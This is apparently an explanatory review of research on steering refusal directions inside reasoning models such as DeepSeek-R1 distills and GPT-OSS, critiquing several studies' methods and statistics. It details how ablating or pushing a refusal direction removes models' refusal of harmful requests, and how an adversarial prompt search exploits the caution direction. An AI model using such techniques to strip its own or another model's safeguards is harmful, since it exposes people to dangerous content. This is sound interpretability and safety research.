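# Activation steering inside reasoning traces as a test of safety mechanisms

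## Reasoning traces, refusal directions and how steering tests them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Researchers use it to study safety behaviour because it allows a direct test. If some internal quantity produces a refusal, changing only that quantity should change whether the model refuses.

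The best-known result of this kind comes from chat models, which start their reply as soon as the user's prompt ends. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS first write out their working, called a reasoning trace. After a long trace, a model sometimes answers a harmful request that it would otherwise have refused. One possible explanation is *decay*, in which the signal in the model's activations that favours refusal weakens as the trace grows. Another is *override*, in which that signal survives but a competing signal, such as one that pushes the model towards completing the task, outweighs it.

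### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Software wraps the user's prompt in a template of fixed tokens. The ones between the prompt and the reasoning trace are called end-of-instruction tokens. The trace ends with a few more fixed tokens, called end-of-thinking tokens, and the answer follows them. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) writes the trace as a sequence of sentences, $R = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$, and the answer as $A$. The model generates $R$ and $A$ by the same process.

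In a chat model, the first generated token is already part of the reply, so whatever settles a refusal must have happened by the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that in a reasoning model, the outcome could form at the transition from prompt to reasoning trace, anywhere within the trace, or at the transition from trace to answer. This is usually called a "decision", which need only mean the point after which the outcome stops varying.

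There is a case for each location. The model has processed the whole request by the end-of-instruction tokens, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set, had the same outcome with and without thinking. But every sentence of a trace becomes input to the next, so an early remark that a request looks dangerous, or like a harmless exercise, influences everything after it. The end-of-thinking tokens come last before the answer, so the model can draw on both the prompt and the finished trace there.

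### The residual stream and the refusal direction

At each token position, a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

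$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms what is already at a position. Unroll the recursion and the stream at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything that the components have written so far. An experimenter who adds one more vector is therefore doing what the model's own parts do all the time.

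An edit to a model's activations at one position can affect later positions in two ways. Attention heads carry its effect forward inside the network. The edit can also change which token the model writes, and that token stays in the context after the experimenter switches the edit off. In a chat model such tokens can appear only in the reply, while in a reasoning model they can appear anywhere in the trace.

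To find a direction for refusal, researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the residual stream $x(t)$ for each request $t$ at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t), \qquad r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

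Averaging removes much of the variation between requests, such as wording and length, and keeps what separates the two sets. The vector $r$ is the refusal direction, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. The name is slightly too specific, because harmful and harmless requests differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses them, and a difference of means cannot separate these two properties when they occur together. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a contrast closer to refusal itself by comparing prompts that the model consistently refuses with prompts that it consistently answers.

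Two edits make use of the direction. *Activation addition* pushes the stream along it by a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat r.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards refusal, a negative one towards compliance. (Some papers add multiples of the unscaled $r$, which changes only the units of $\alpha$.) *Directional ablation* removes whatever component of the stream lies along the direction:

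$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r.$$

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, though a real stream has several thousand dimensions. Let $h = (3, 1)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection of $h$ on $\hat r$ is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$, which is the amount of "refusal" in this activation. Ablation subtracts $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)$ and leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose projection is zero. Adding twice the direction gives $(3, 1) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6)$, whose projection is $4.6$. Ablation doesn't change an activation that has no component along $\hat r$, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount.

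### One direction in chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both edits to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. None of these models wrote a reasoning trace. For each model, they computed difference-of-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for every combination of layer and end-of-instruction token. They then used separate validation sets of 32 instructions each to choose a single vector. Ablating it had to suppress refusal while barely changing the model's output on harmless requests, and adding it had to produce refusal. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the opening words of a refusal.

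They tested the chosen vectors on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. The unedited models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at all layers and positions reduced refusals and led to unsafe completions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The paper describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

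The models lost little general ability, with an average drop of under 1% across standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, though one 7-billion-parameter model lost 6.3 points on grade-school mathematics. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose questions are close to the topics that models refuse.

The effect of removing the refusal direction varies considerably. On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, with each model's default system prompt in place, an edit equivalent to ablation raised the compliance rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%, but that of Llama-2 7B only from 0% to 22.6%. Without its system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the edited Llama-2 complied with 79.9% of requests. So a few sentences in the context could preserve much of Llama-2's refusal behavior after the direction was removed,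 although the same guidelines had almost no effect on the edited Qwen 7B. Context may also matter when testing reasoning models, because a reasoning trace adds far more text than a system prompt does.

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and concede that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular). Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and benign prompts. Ablation distinguished the directions better, since removing the safety-derived one still left refusal rates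 of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on categories unrelated to safety. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure that represents it. In reasoning models, a single direction has controlled refusal even less reliably.

### What the experimenter has to choose

A steering experiment on a reasoning model requires several choices that never arise with a chat model, and papers that seem to disagree often differ in these choices.

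The token position at which a refusal direction is extracted matters because the residual stream may encode refusal differently at the end of the prompt than after a long trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, extract one direction at the last end-of-instruction token and another at the last end-of-thinking token. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare extraction at the end of the prompt with an average over all tokens of the trace. Because the end-of-thinking direction is extracted after a complete trace, Yang and colleagues did not use it in conditions where the model had no trace or had not yet written one.

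Arditi et al. and Yang et al. both add their vector at every token position. That is a strong intervention but a poor way to find out when the signal matters. Editing only the prompt, the last stretch of the trace or the closing tokens tests a narrower claim, and is better suited to claims about decay because they concern change over time.

The choice with no real counterpart in chat models concerns the trace itself. Yang and colleagues, working with a distilled reasoning model (a smaller model trained to imitate the traces of a larger one), used four arrangements:

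- They kept the trace from the unsteered run and let the steered model rewrite only the answer. The edit then works against a text that already argues for refusal.
- They removed the trace, which brings the reasoning model close to a chat model.
- They let the model write a new trace under steering, so that the edit could act through the words as well as through the activations.
- They took a trace written under steering, switched the steering off, and let the model answer. Whatever effect remained had to come from the text.

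If a paper reports only the third arrangement, readers cannot tell whether the steering vector acted on the answer or on the trace that led to it.

### Counting compliance

The outcome measure is usually the share of harmful requests that the model answers, called the compliance rate or, in many papers, the attack success rate. The easiest way to compute it is to search each reply for stock phrases of apology or inability and count the rest as compliance. In examples from Arditi and colleagues, this method counted a reply as a refusal because it opened with one, though it went on to supply harmful content, and counted a harmless reply as compliance because it contained no refusal phrase. They therefore added a safety score from a second model, trained to classify content as safe or unsafe.

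Phrase matching does worse on reasoning models. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 responses by hand and found that phrase matching agreed with their labels 68% of the time, compared with 86% for a classifier model. Phrase matching recognised every compliant response but only 36% of the refusals, mistaking the rest for compliance, so it would make any steering vector look more powerful than it was.

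Yamaguchi and colleagues use StrongREJECT, an automated evaluator that scores each reply between 0 and 1 based on whether it refuses and, if not, how specific and convincing it is. The evaluator receives only the prompt and the final answer, not the trace. This suits a study of refusal, but it means a model scores as safe if it works out harmful details in its trace and then declines to answer. Steering can also make a model produce text that never reaches an answer. In their ablation tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues score these unfinished replies as 0 so that they don't inflate compliance.

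Many of these experiments also use about 100 prompts, so a gap of a few percentage points between conditions is weak evidence of a real difference. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 5 percentage points at $p = 0.5$ and $n = 100$.

### Why a probe is not enough

Much of the evidence about signals inside a trace comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a refusal is coming. If a probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

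High probe accuracy can also be easy to achieve. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes for politically sensitive content that reached 100% accuracy, but a probe trained to separate food from technology also reached 100%. With few examples and thousands of dimensions, some boundary will nearly always separate two sets of texts. Statistical significance is a stricter test, but passing it doesn't show that a direction affects behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated three probe directions. Removing those with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed no behaviour, although even the lower score was comfortably above chance. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, reduced the behaviour under study by 4.8 percentage points.

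An intervention avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the quantity and then observes the behaviour. If ablating a direction stops the model from refusing, then something along that direction contributed to refusal. But a null result does not show that the model doesn't use the information. Barez and colleagues explain that a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. A positive result can also mislead if the steered direction overlaps with another one. In the two-dimensional example, an experimenter might steer along $(1, 0)$, believing that it encodes an unrelated trait. Its cosine with the refusal direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $0.6$, so a push of 2 along $(1, 0)$ also shifts the refusal projection by 1.2.

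Steering a model towards another trait can also change how often it refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness", and compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 42%. Across six models, the size of such shifts correlated with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises the same objection to studies that steer a model's awareness of being tested and attribute the change in safety behaviour to that awareness, because the vector may have acted on refusal directly. Joad and colleagues use random directions of equal length as a control, which tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect but does not rule out overlap with the refusal direction. To address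 overlap, the experimenter has to measure the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction, or remove their shared component before steering.

### What decay and override predict

Decay and override both predict that after a long reasoning trace, the model will answer requests it would have refused after a short one. They differ in what they predict about the model's activations. If the refusal signal has decayed, it should be low late in the trace, and restoring it there should restore refusal. If something has overridden the signal, the signal should still be present late in the trace, and removing whatever overrides it should restore refusal.

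These tests need more care than they seem to. As a simplified example, suppose the model refuses when the margin $s - c$ is positive, where $s$ is the safety signal and $c$ is the competing one. Early in the trace, $s = 5$ and $c = 2$. Under decay, $s$ falls to 1 while $c$ stays at 2, and under override, $c$ rises to 6 while $s$ stays at 5. In both cases the late margin is $-1$ and the model answers.

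| Edit late in the trace | Decay ($s = 1$, $c = 2$) | Override ($s = 5$, $c = 6$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, answers | −1, answers |
| Add 10 to the safety signal | 9, refuses | 9, refuses |
| Delete the competing signal | 1, refuses | 5, refuses |
| Reset the safety signal to its early value | 3, refuses | −1, answers |
| Reset the competing signal to its early value | −1, answers | 3, refuses |

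A large push towards refusal works under both hypotheses. It would be odd if it didn't, given that the same push made chat models refuse to discuss yoga. Deleting the competitor outright can also work under both. What separates the hypotheses is an edit that returns one quantity to the value it had earlier and goes no further. For the safety signal that edit is

$$h'_{\text{late}} = h_{\text{late}} + \left(\hat r^\top h_{\text{early}} - \hat r^\top h_{\text{late}}\right)\hat r,$$

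a relative of activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run of the model into another. Harmless requests have to go through the same procedure, to make sure that the restored signal brings back refusal of harmful requests in particular.

Real networks need not subtract one number from another, and both things could happen in the same trace. Measuring $s$ is also more complicated than the table implies. A direction extracted at the end of the prompt may be a poor fit for activations deep in a trace, in which case a low reading shows only that the signal no longer lies along that direction. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a poor probe result that a model does not encode a property. To show decay convincingly, an experiment would also need to find a low signal along a direction extracted from late positions.

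The signal may also persist, with no competitor, while later layers no longer use it, which would fit neither hypothesis. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful requests, describes a closely related problem.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* notes that the encoding may have degraded the model's representation of harm, or left it intact and disrupted only its use downstream. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these two cases. The study tried to do so with a probe transferred from other prompts, but withdrew the attempt as unreliable. The distinction matters because a degraded representation calls for more or better safety data, while an intact one that later layers fail to use calls for fixing how those layers process it.

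## Steering refusal with the trace fixed, removed or rewritten

Steering can change a reasoning model's answer directly, through the activations, or indirectly, through the words of the trace. Yang and colleagues varied the trace to separate these two effects. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the much larger R1.

They computed refusal directions from 100 harmful requests that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones, then tested the directions on 100 other harmful requests. Without steering, the model refuses all the test requests, so compliance starts at 0%. In each steered run, they pushed the residual stream away from refusal at one layer and every token position. They repeated this for different layers, and the steered rates below are the highest for any layer.

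| Trace that the model reads | Answer written without steering | Answer written with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from the unsteered run | 0% | 39% or 43% |
| None | not reported | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | 48% | 94% |

The 43% comes from the direction extracted at the end-of-thinking tokens. All the other steered figures, including the 39%, come from the end-of-instruction direction.

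### The case for joint encoding

With the original trace in place, steering reversed 39% of refusals, far fewer than similar edits reverse in chat models. Yang and colleagues suspected that the trace was the reason, because the steered model could not rewrite it. When they removed it, compliance rose to 70%, which they took as evidence that the original trace had been reinforcing refusal. This was still lower than in chat models, which write their whole output under steering, so they let the model write its trace under steering too, and compliance reached 94%. To test whether the new trace was enough by itself, they gave it to the unsteered model, and 48% of the answers complied.

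They conclude that the activations and the written trace carry refusal jointly. Steering against an unchanged trace gets less than halfway to 94%, and a changed trace without steering gets only about halfway. (The abstract describes the rewritten trace as retaining "48% of this effect", but 48% is the compliance rate. As a share of the effect it is 48/94, or 51%.)

The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let $C(a, b)$ be the compliance rate when steering is on ($a = 1$) or off ($a = 0$) during the answer, and on or off ($b = 1$ or $0$) while the model writes the trace. The total effect of steering then splits into a direct part, with the trace held constant, and an indirect part that passes through the rewritten trace:

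$$C(1,1) - C(0,0) = \underbrace{C(1,1) - C(0,1)}_{\text{direct: } 94 - 48 = 46} + \underbrace{C(0,1) - C(0,0)}_{\text{indirect: } 48 - 0 = 48}.$$

Switching on steering during the answer first instead gives a direct part of $39 - 0 = 39$ points and an indirect part of $94 - 39 = 55$ points. In either order, each route accounts for roughly half of the total. The label "direct" is slightly inexact, because Yang and colleagues steer at every token position, so the edit also changes how the model reads the prompt and the trace.

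The rates also imply that the model complied with at least seven requests only when it had both a rewritten trace and active steering. It complied with 94 requests under the full intervention, but with at most $39 + 48 = 87$ under one or both of the partial interventions. The true number is probably higher than seven, since the 39 and the 48 presumably include some of the same requests. The minimum of seven assumes that the classifier labelled every answer correctly and that the same layer produced all three rates.

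In Yang and colleagues' experiments, steering reversed 39 refusals while the trace stayed word for word the same. This contradicts a statement in their paper that steering "does not directly flip the final decision" but biases the trace.

A transformer can use text only by computing activations from it, so the trace always acts through the activations. "Jointly encoded" could also wrongly suggest that refusal is stored separately in the activations and the text. In the 48% condition, the unsteered model receives the prompt and the rewritten trace as plain tokens and computes every activation from scratch, which isolates the part of steering's effect that is carried by the trace's wording.

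This makes it a stricter test than switching an edit off when the trace ends. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) switched the edit off in this way on the same model in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, ablating a direction extracted from trace tokens. Replies scored 0.69 for harmfulness when they edited only the trace tokens and 0.78 when they edited all tokens. Their edit changed the activations at the trace positions as well as the words, and the model can still attend to those activations while it writes the answer. That may be why so much more of their effect remained, though the two studies also differ in direction, type of edit and scoring.

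### The missing baseline

The claim that the original trace reinforces refusal is based on the rise from 39% to 70%. Removing the trace could cause that rise in two ways, and we would need the value missing from the table to distinguish them.

If the unsteered model complies with 31% of these requests when it has no trace, then steering adds 39 points without a trace, the same as with one. In that case, the trace would make refusal more likely but wouldn't make the model more resistant to steering. If the unsteered model without a trace complies with none, then steering adds 70 points, and the original trace blocks a large part of that effect. Yang and colleagues interpret their result in the second way, but they report no unsteered run without a trace in the main results or the appendix.

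Two other groups have run the same model with and without a trace, using no steering. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced an empty trace by placing the closing marker straight after the opening one. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the model with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of unsafe or compliant answers on three public sets of harmful requests.

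| Study and request set | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, StrongREJECT | 53.4% | 0.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, StrongREJECT | 32.3% | 3.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, HarmBench | 65.0% | 10.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 71.1% | 27.0% |

WildJailbreak's requests are worded to get past a model's safeguards, so the other two sets are closer to the plain requests that Yang and colleagues used. On those two sets, compliance without a trace ranges from 0.3% to 10.2%. Even with a baseline of 10%, steering would add 60 percentage points without a trace, compared with 39 with the original trace. Yang and colleagues' interpretation is therefore probably right, but it depends on figures obtained with different requests and judges.

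Measured compliance depends a good deal on the judge. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score the table's figures, which put the model's compliance at 32.3% on StrongREJECT and 71.1% on WildJailbreak. In their main results, where DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge, the same model's compliance was 52.9% and 59.2% respectively. One unsteered run on the original 100 requests would have taken little compute and settled the matter.

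### Only traces that ended in refusal

In every row of the outside figures, the model complied far more often with a trace than without one. This is a second problem, because the trace appears to weaken refusal rather than reinforce it.

The findings probably differ because the studies selected requests differently. Yang and colleagues tested only requests that the model had refused after reasoning. Jiang and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, used all the requests in their sets, including many where the trace led to a harmful answer. The finding that the trace works against steering therefore applies to traces that ended in refusal, not to reasoning in general, which made this model less safe on average.

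Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could defend a model by detecting a refusal signal in its activations and suppressing the trace. Jiang and colleagues' results support this for ordinary prompts. Across six distilled R1 models, an empty trace raised the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT to between 95.2% and 99.7%. The defence would help much less against someone who can edit activations while the model runs. Steering still produced 70% compliance without a trace, compared with 94% when the model wrote its trace under steering.

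The traces differ even among requests that ended in refusal. In one appendix example, the unsteered trace discusses the harmful request at some length before concluding that it is wrong, and the answer declines. In the example where a steered model complies with its original trace in place, that trace had already treated the request as a task to carry out, with only passing remarks about legality. Steering may have succeeded mainly where the original trace already leaned toward compliance, but this is a guess, because Yang and colleagues don't break down the 39% by what the traces contain.

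Jiang and colleagues scored traces and answers separately for the R1 family, from 1.5 billion parameters up to the full R1. On StrongREJECT, 42.8% of responses had a safe trace, and only about 4% of those led to an unsafe answer. The other 57.2% had an unsafe trace, and about 61% of those led to an unsafe answer. The content of a trace therefore predicts the answer well, but a large minority of unsafe traces still led to a safe answer. This fits the 48% condition, in which the unsteered model refused about half the time despite reading a trace rewritten by steering. Jiang and colleagues' figures are correlations, though, and a request that is hard to refuse could produce both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer.

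It is also unclear which words in a rewritten trace affect compliance. Yang and colleagues noticed that unsteered traces contain long discussions of ethical reasons and steered ones omit them, but they inspected only some of the traces. They did not test whether deleting the ethical passages from an original trace would raise compliance.

### Decoding, layers and the classifier

All the runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes the experiment reproducible but gives only one trace per request. A 0% baseline therefore means only that this one trace led to refusal, and other traces for the same request might not. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw this problem with the same model. They chose test requests whose replies had scored below 0.03 for harmfulness, then sampled five new replies to each from the unedited model. The average score rose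 to 0.14.

The 48% condition needs a similar control. A rewritten trace differs from the original partly because steering pushed it towards compliance and partly because any newly sampled trace would differ. The experimenter could sample a second trace without steering, give it to the model and measure compliance. If the 0.14 figure is indicative, the model would comply with some of the 48 requests under this control too, but probably not most of them.

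Reporting the best layer inflates the steered rates. When several layers have similar true rates, the highest measured rate tends to come from a layer that scored above its true rate by chance on these 100 requests. Arditi and colleagues avoided this by choosing their direction on separate validation requests, a step that Yang and colleagues do not describe. The bias affects all the steered conditions, so it partly cancels in comparisons between them. It can't plausibly explain the larger gaps. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the difference between 39% and 70% is about 4.6 standard errors, and the difference between 70% and 94% is about the same. The four-point advantage of the end-of-thinking direction over the end-of-instruction direction could easily be due to chance.

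The classifier adds another source of error. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard, which had matched 86% of their 50 hand labels. A larger check by Jiang and colleagues supports that choice. They labelled 272 responses from six reasoning models, including this one, and found 88.2% agreement for Llama Guard and 70.2% for phrase matching.

An accuracy of 86% is still low enough to shift the results. Llama Guard recognised 88% of the compliant responses and 84% of the refusals, so it mistook 16% of refusals for compliance. If $p$ is the true compliance rate and $q$ the measured one, then

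$$q = 0.88\,p + 0.16\,(1 - p), \qquad p = \frac{q - 0.16}{0.72}.$$

This correction turns 39% into 32%, 48% into 44% and 70% into 75%, which leaves their order unchanged. But it fails at the extremes, because with these error rates Llama Guard could never report less than 16% or more than 88%, and the measured rates include 0% and 94%. The 0% is easy to explain if Llama Guard also selected the requests, because any refusal it mislabelled would have been excluded. The 94% implies that it makes fewer mistakes on fully steered responses than on the 50 labelled ones. Its error rates therefore seem to vary between conditions, so a single correction can't remove the errors.

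Some answers are also hard to classify. One appendix example of compliance, from the run with the end-of-thinking direction, summarises harmful approaches in general terms and then recommends against them. A person could reasonably label it as compliance or refusal.

The most serious limitation is that all these results come from one model, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Distillation trained it to imitate another model's traces, which may have made its answers follow the text of a trace more or less closely than those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Testing the leading commercial models in the same way would require access to their activations and unaltered traces, which their developers don't provide.

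### What the 48% implies for decay and override

In the 48% condition, only the text of the steered run carries over, yet the model complies with about half of the requests it had refused. A change in refusal late in a trace therefore need not come from a change in a quantity the model has stored since the prompt. The model may instead have written something different and computed a different result from it.

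In these models, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones, so the activations at the end-of-instruction tokens depend only on the prompt. They are the same whether the original or the rewritten trace follows. For the 48 requests, the model therefore complied even though any refusal signal in its prompt activations was the same as when it refused.

That rules out a weaker refusal signal at the prompt as the cause, but it doesn't show that the trace overrode the signal. The signal may have been low when the model began its answer, because a trace without ethical objections gives later tokens less to compute it from. Or it may have been as high as before, and the text may have pushed the model more strongly towards finishing a task it had already started. Yang and colleagues measured only behaviour. Projecting the activations at the end-of-thinking tokens onto a refusal direction,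 for both the original and rewritten traces, would help distinguish these cases.

If the projection did turn out to be low, "decay" would be a misleading name, because the decay hypothesis is that the signal weakens as the trace grows. A signal that is low because of the trace's content could be just as low after three sentences. Attributing a drop to length requires varying the length while keeping the content comparable, which is difficult when the model writes the text itself. Jiang and colleagues forced this same model to keep reasoning, either by blocking its first ten attempts to stop or by requiring 10,000 tokens. Safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 46.6% to 61.3%, whereas decay with length alone would predict a fall. But they could also insert a word such as "Wait" at each blocked attempt, which invites the model to reconsider, so the content changed along with the length.

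The same problem affects attempts to restore a weakened refusal signal. If an experimenter raises the signal late in a trace and the model refuses, the signal may have acted directly on the answer, or it may have led the model to write a cautious sentence that then caused the refusal. To check this with the reused-trace condition, the experimenter keeps the text written after the edit, switches the edit off, recomputes the activations from the text, and measures how much of the refusal remains.

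## Refusal directions taken from the prompt and from the trace

A refusal direction in a reasoning model can be taken from the end-of-instruction tokens, as in chat models, or from the trace. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tried both in successive versions of one paper. In the 2025 workshop version, they studied only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and concluded that this model decides inside its trace whether to refuse. They added three more models in the 2026 revision, and in those three, a direction taken from the trace worked no better than one taken from the end of the prompt.

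### The caution direction

For the workshop version, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the model on harmful requests and kept 81 replies that were either clear refusals or clearly harmful answers. They averaged the activations over an early stretch of each trace, then subtracted the mean for the harmful answers from the mean for the refusals. They named the result the "caution" direction because it lined up most closely with passages about legal and ethical consequences. In one example, the trace first treats the request as a task, then turns cautious for a few passages, and the model refuses.

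A probe predicted the outcome better from trace activations than from end-of-instruction activations, which was part of the evidence for using the trace. Ablation also supported the trace. On 116 other requests that the model had refused, ablating the caution direction raised the average harmfulness score from about 0 to 0.71 or 0.78, depending on the examples used to compute the direction. Ablating a direction from the end-of-instruction tokens raised the score only to 0.06. This result also serves as a control, showing that ablating just any direction is not enough.

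Editing only the trace tokens changed the answer, giving a score of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for editing every token. Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran the opposite edit, adding the caution direction on requests that the model had answered. The average score fell from 0.93 to 0.24 when they edited every token, and to 0.34 when they edited only the trace. For both edits, changing the trace tokens alone produced more than 85% of the full effect. The fall from 0.93 is somewhat inflated because the requests were selected for having one sampled reply that scored above 0.85, so new replies would probably have scored lower even without an edit. The paper measures this drift for refused requests but not for answered ones.

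The comparison between the two directions was also biased towards the trace. Both came from the same layer, which Yamaguchi and colleagues chose because trace activations separated refusals from harmful answers best there. Each label also came from a single sampled reply, while the end-of-instruction activations are identical for every reply to a given prompt. If the model refuses a prompt on some samples and answers it on others, the label for those activations is partly luck, which blurs the difference of means. Trace activations come from the same sample as the label, so this problem affects them much less. The probe comparison has the same flaw, and a more obvious one is that a trace often discusses whether to help.

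The paper's last experiment changed the prompt instead of the activations. An automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded on 57% of requests when it also penalised activation along the caution direction early in the trace, compared with 31% without the penalty and about 17% for unmodified requests. This is weaker evidence than ablation because an optimised prompt changes much more than one direction, and because 57% is the best result from four penalty weights.

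### Two directions in four models

The 2026 revision fixed both the layer and the labels. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace, giving 25 scores per prompt.

The end-of-instruction direction comes from comparing prompts where at least 80% of the scores indicated refusal with prompts where at least 80% indicated a harmful answer, with activations averaged over the template tokens after the user's message. The trace direction comes from comparing individual traces whose five answers were all refusals with traces whose five answers were all harmful, with activations averaged over every token of the trace. Each label therefore applies to the same prompt or trace whose activations are averaged. Each direction has its own layer in each model.

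They then ablated one direction at a time, at every layer and every token position. The main test used 24 held-out prompts that all four unedited models always refuse. The table gives the average harmfulness score on those prompts, followed by the refusal rate on all 487 held-out prompts.

| Model | Score, trace direction ablated | Score, end-of-instruction direction ablated | Refusals, unedited | Refusals, trace direction ablated | Refusals, end-of-instruction direction ablated |
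|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

The trace direction has a clear advantage only in the Llama model, the one in the workshop paper. In the other three models, the end-of-instruction direction scored slightly higher on the 24 prompts and left slightly more refusals on the full set. These differences on the 24 prompts are too small to mean much. If replies to the same prompt mostly agree, each average has a standard error of up to about 0.1, and these gaps are no larger than the uncertainty in the comparison. The gap in the Llama model is nearly six times its standard error.

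With the end-of-instruction direction ablated in GPT-OSS-20B, nearly every attempt scored close to 0 or close to 1, so the average near 0.5 does not mean that the replies were half harmful. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.489. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$, the standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.496 here, and it reaches that limit only when every score is 0 or 1.

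Many of those zeros were not refusals but unfinished traces, which also count as 0. With the end-of-instruction edit, 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces never finished, against 2.4% without any edit. Some looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. Dividing 0.562 by the 60.1% that finished gives an average of about 0.94 for finished traces. The same correction raises the trace direction's score only from 0.52 to 0.54, because just 4.1% of those traces failed to finish. So although the two edits had similar raw scores in GPT-OSS-20B, their effects were different, and the end-of-instruction direction either broke the trace or removed the refusal almost completely.

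The absolute scores also warrant some caution. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose each layer by its effect on a subset of the held-out prompts, which favours high scores, and they used GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models under test, as the judge.

The weak result for the end-of-instruction direction in the Llama model may come from how the direction was built and applied. Using a direction from the same tokens, Yang and colleagues reversed 39% of this model's refusals when its trace was fixed and 94% when it could rewrite the trace, as it could here. But Yang and colleagues built their direction by contrasting refused harmful requests with harmless ones. They also pushed the activations, which can drive the projection well below zero, instead of ablating the direction, which only brings the projection to zero.

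### Where a direction comes from and where it acts

It is tempting to read the table as a map of where each model decides: in the trace for the Llama model, at the end of the prompt for the others. The experiment can't support that. Every ablation covered the prompt, the trace and the answer, so a direction extracted at the end of the prompt might do all its work in the middle of the trace. The trace-only edits in the workshop version come closer to locating the effect. (Resampling does better still, and the 2026 paper has a separate set of experiments in which the opening sentence of a trace can shift the outcome.)

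Yamaguchi and colleagues also report generally low cosine similarity between the two directions, even though removing either one removed most refusals in three models. They suggest that several directions contribute to refusal. Some of the difference between the directions probably comes from the method, since activations at a few template tokens differ in many ways from an average over pages of reasoning.

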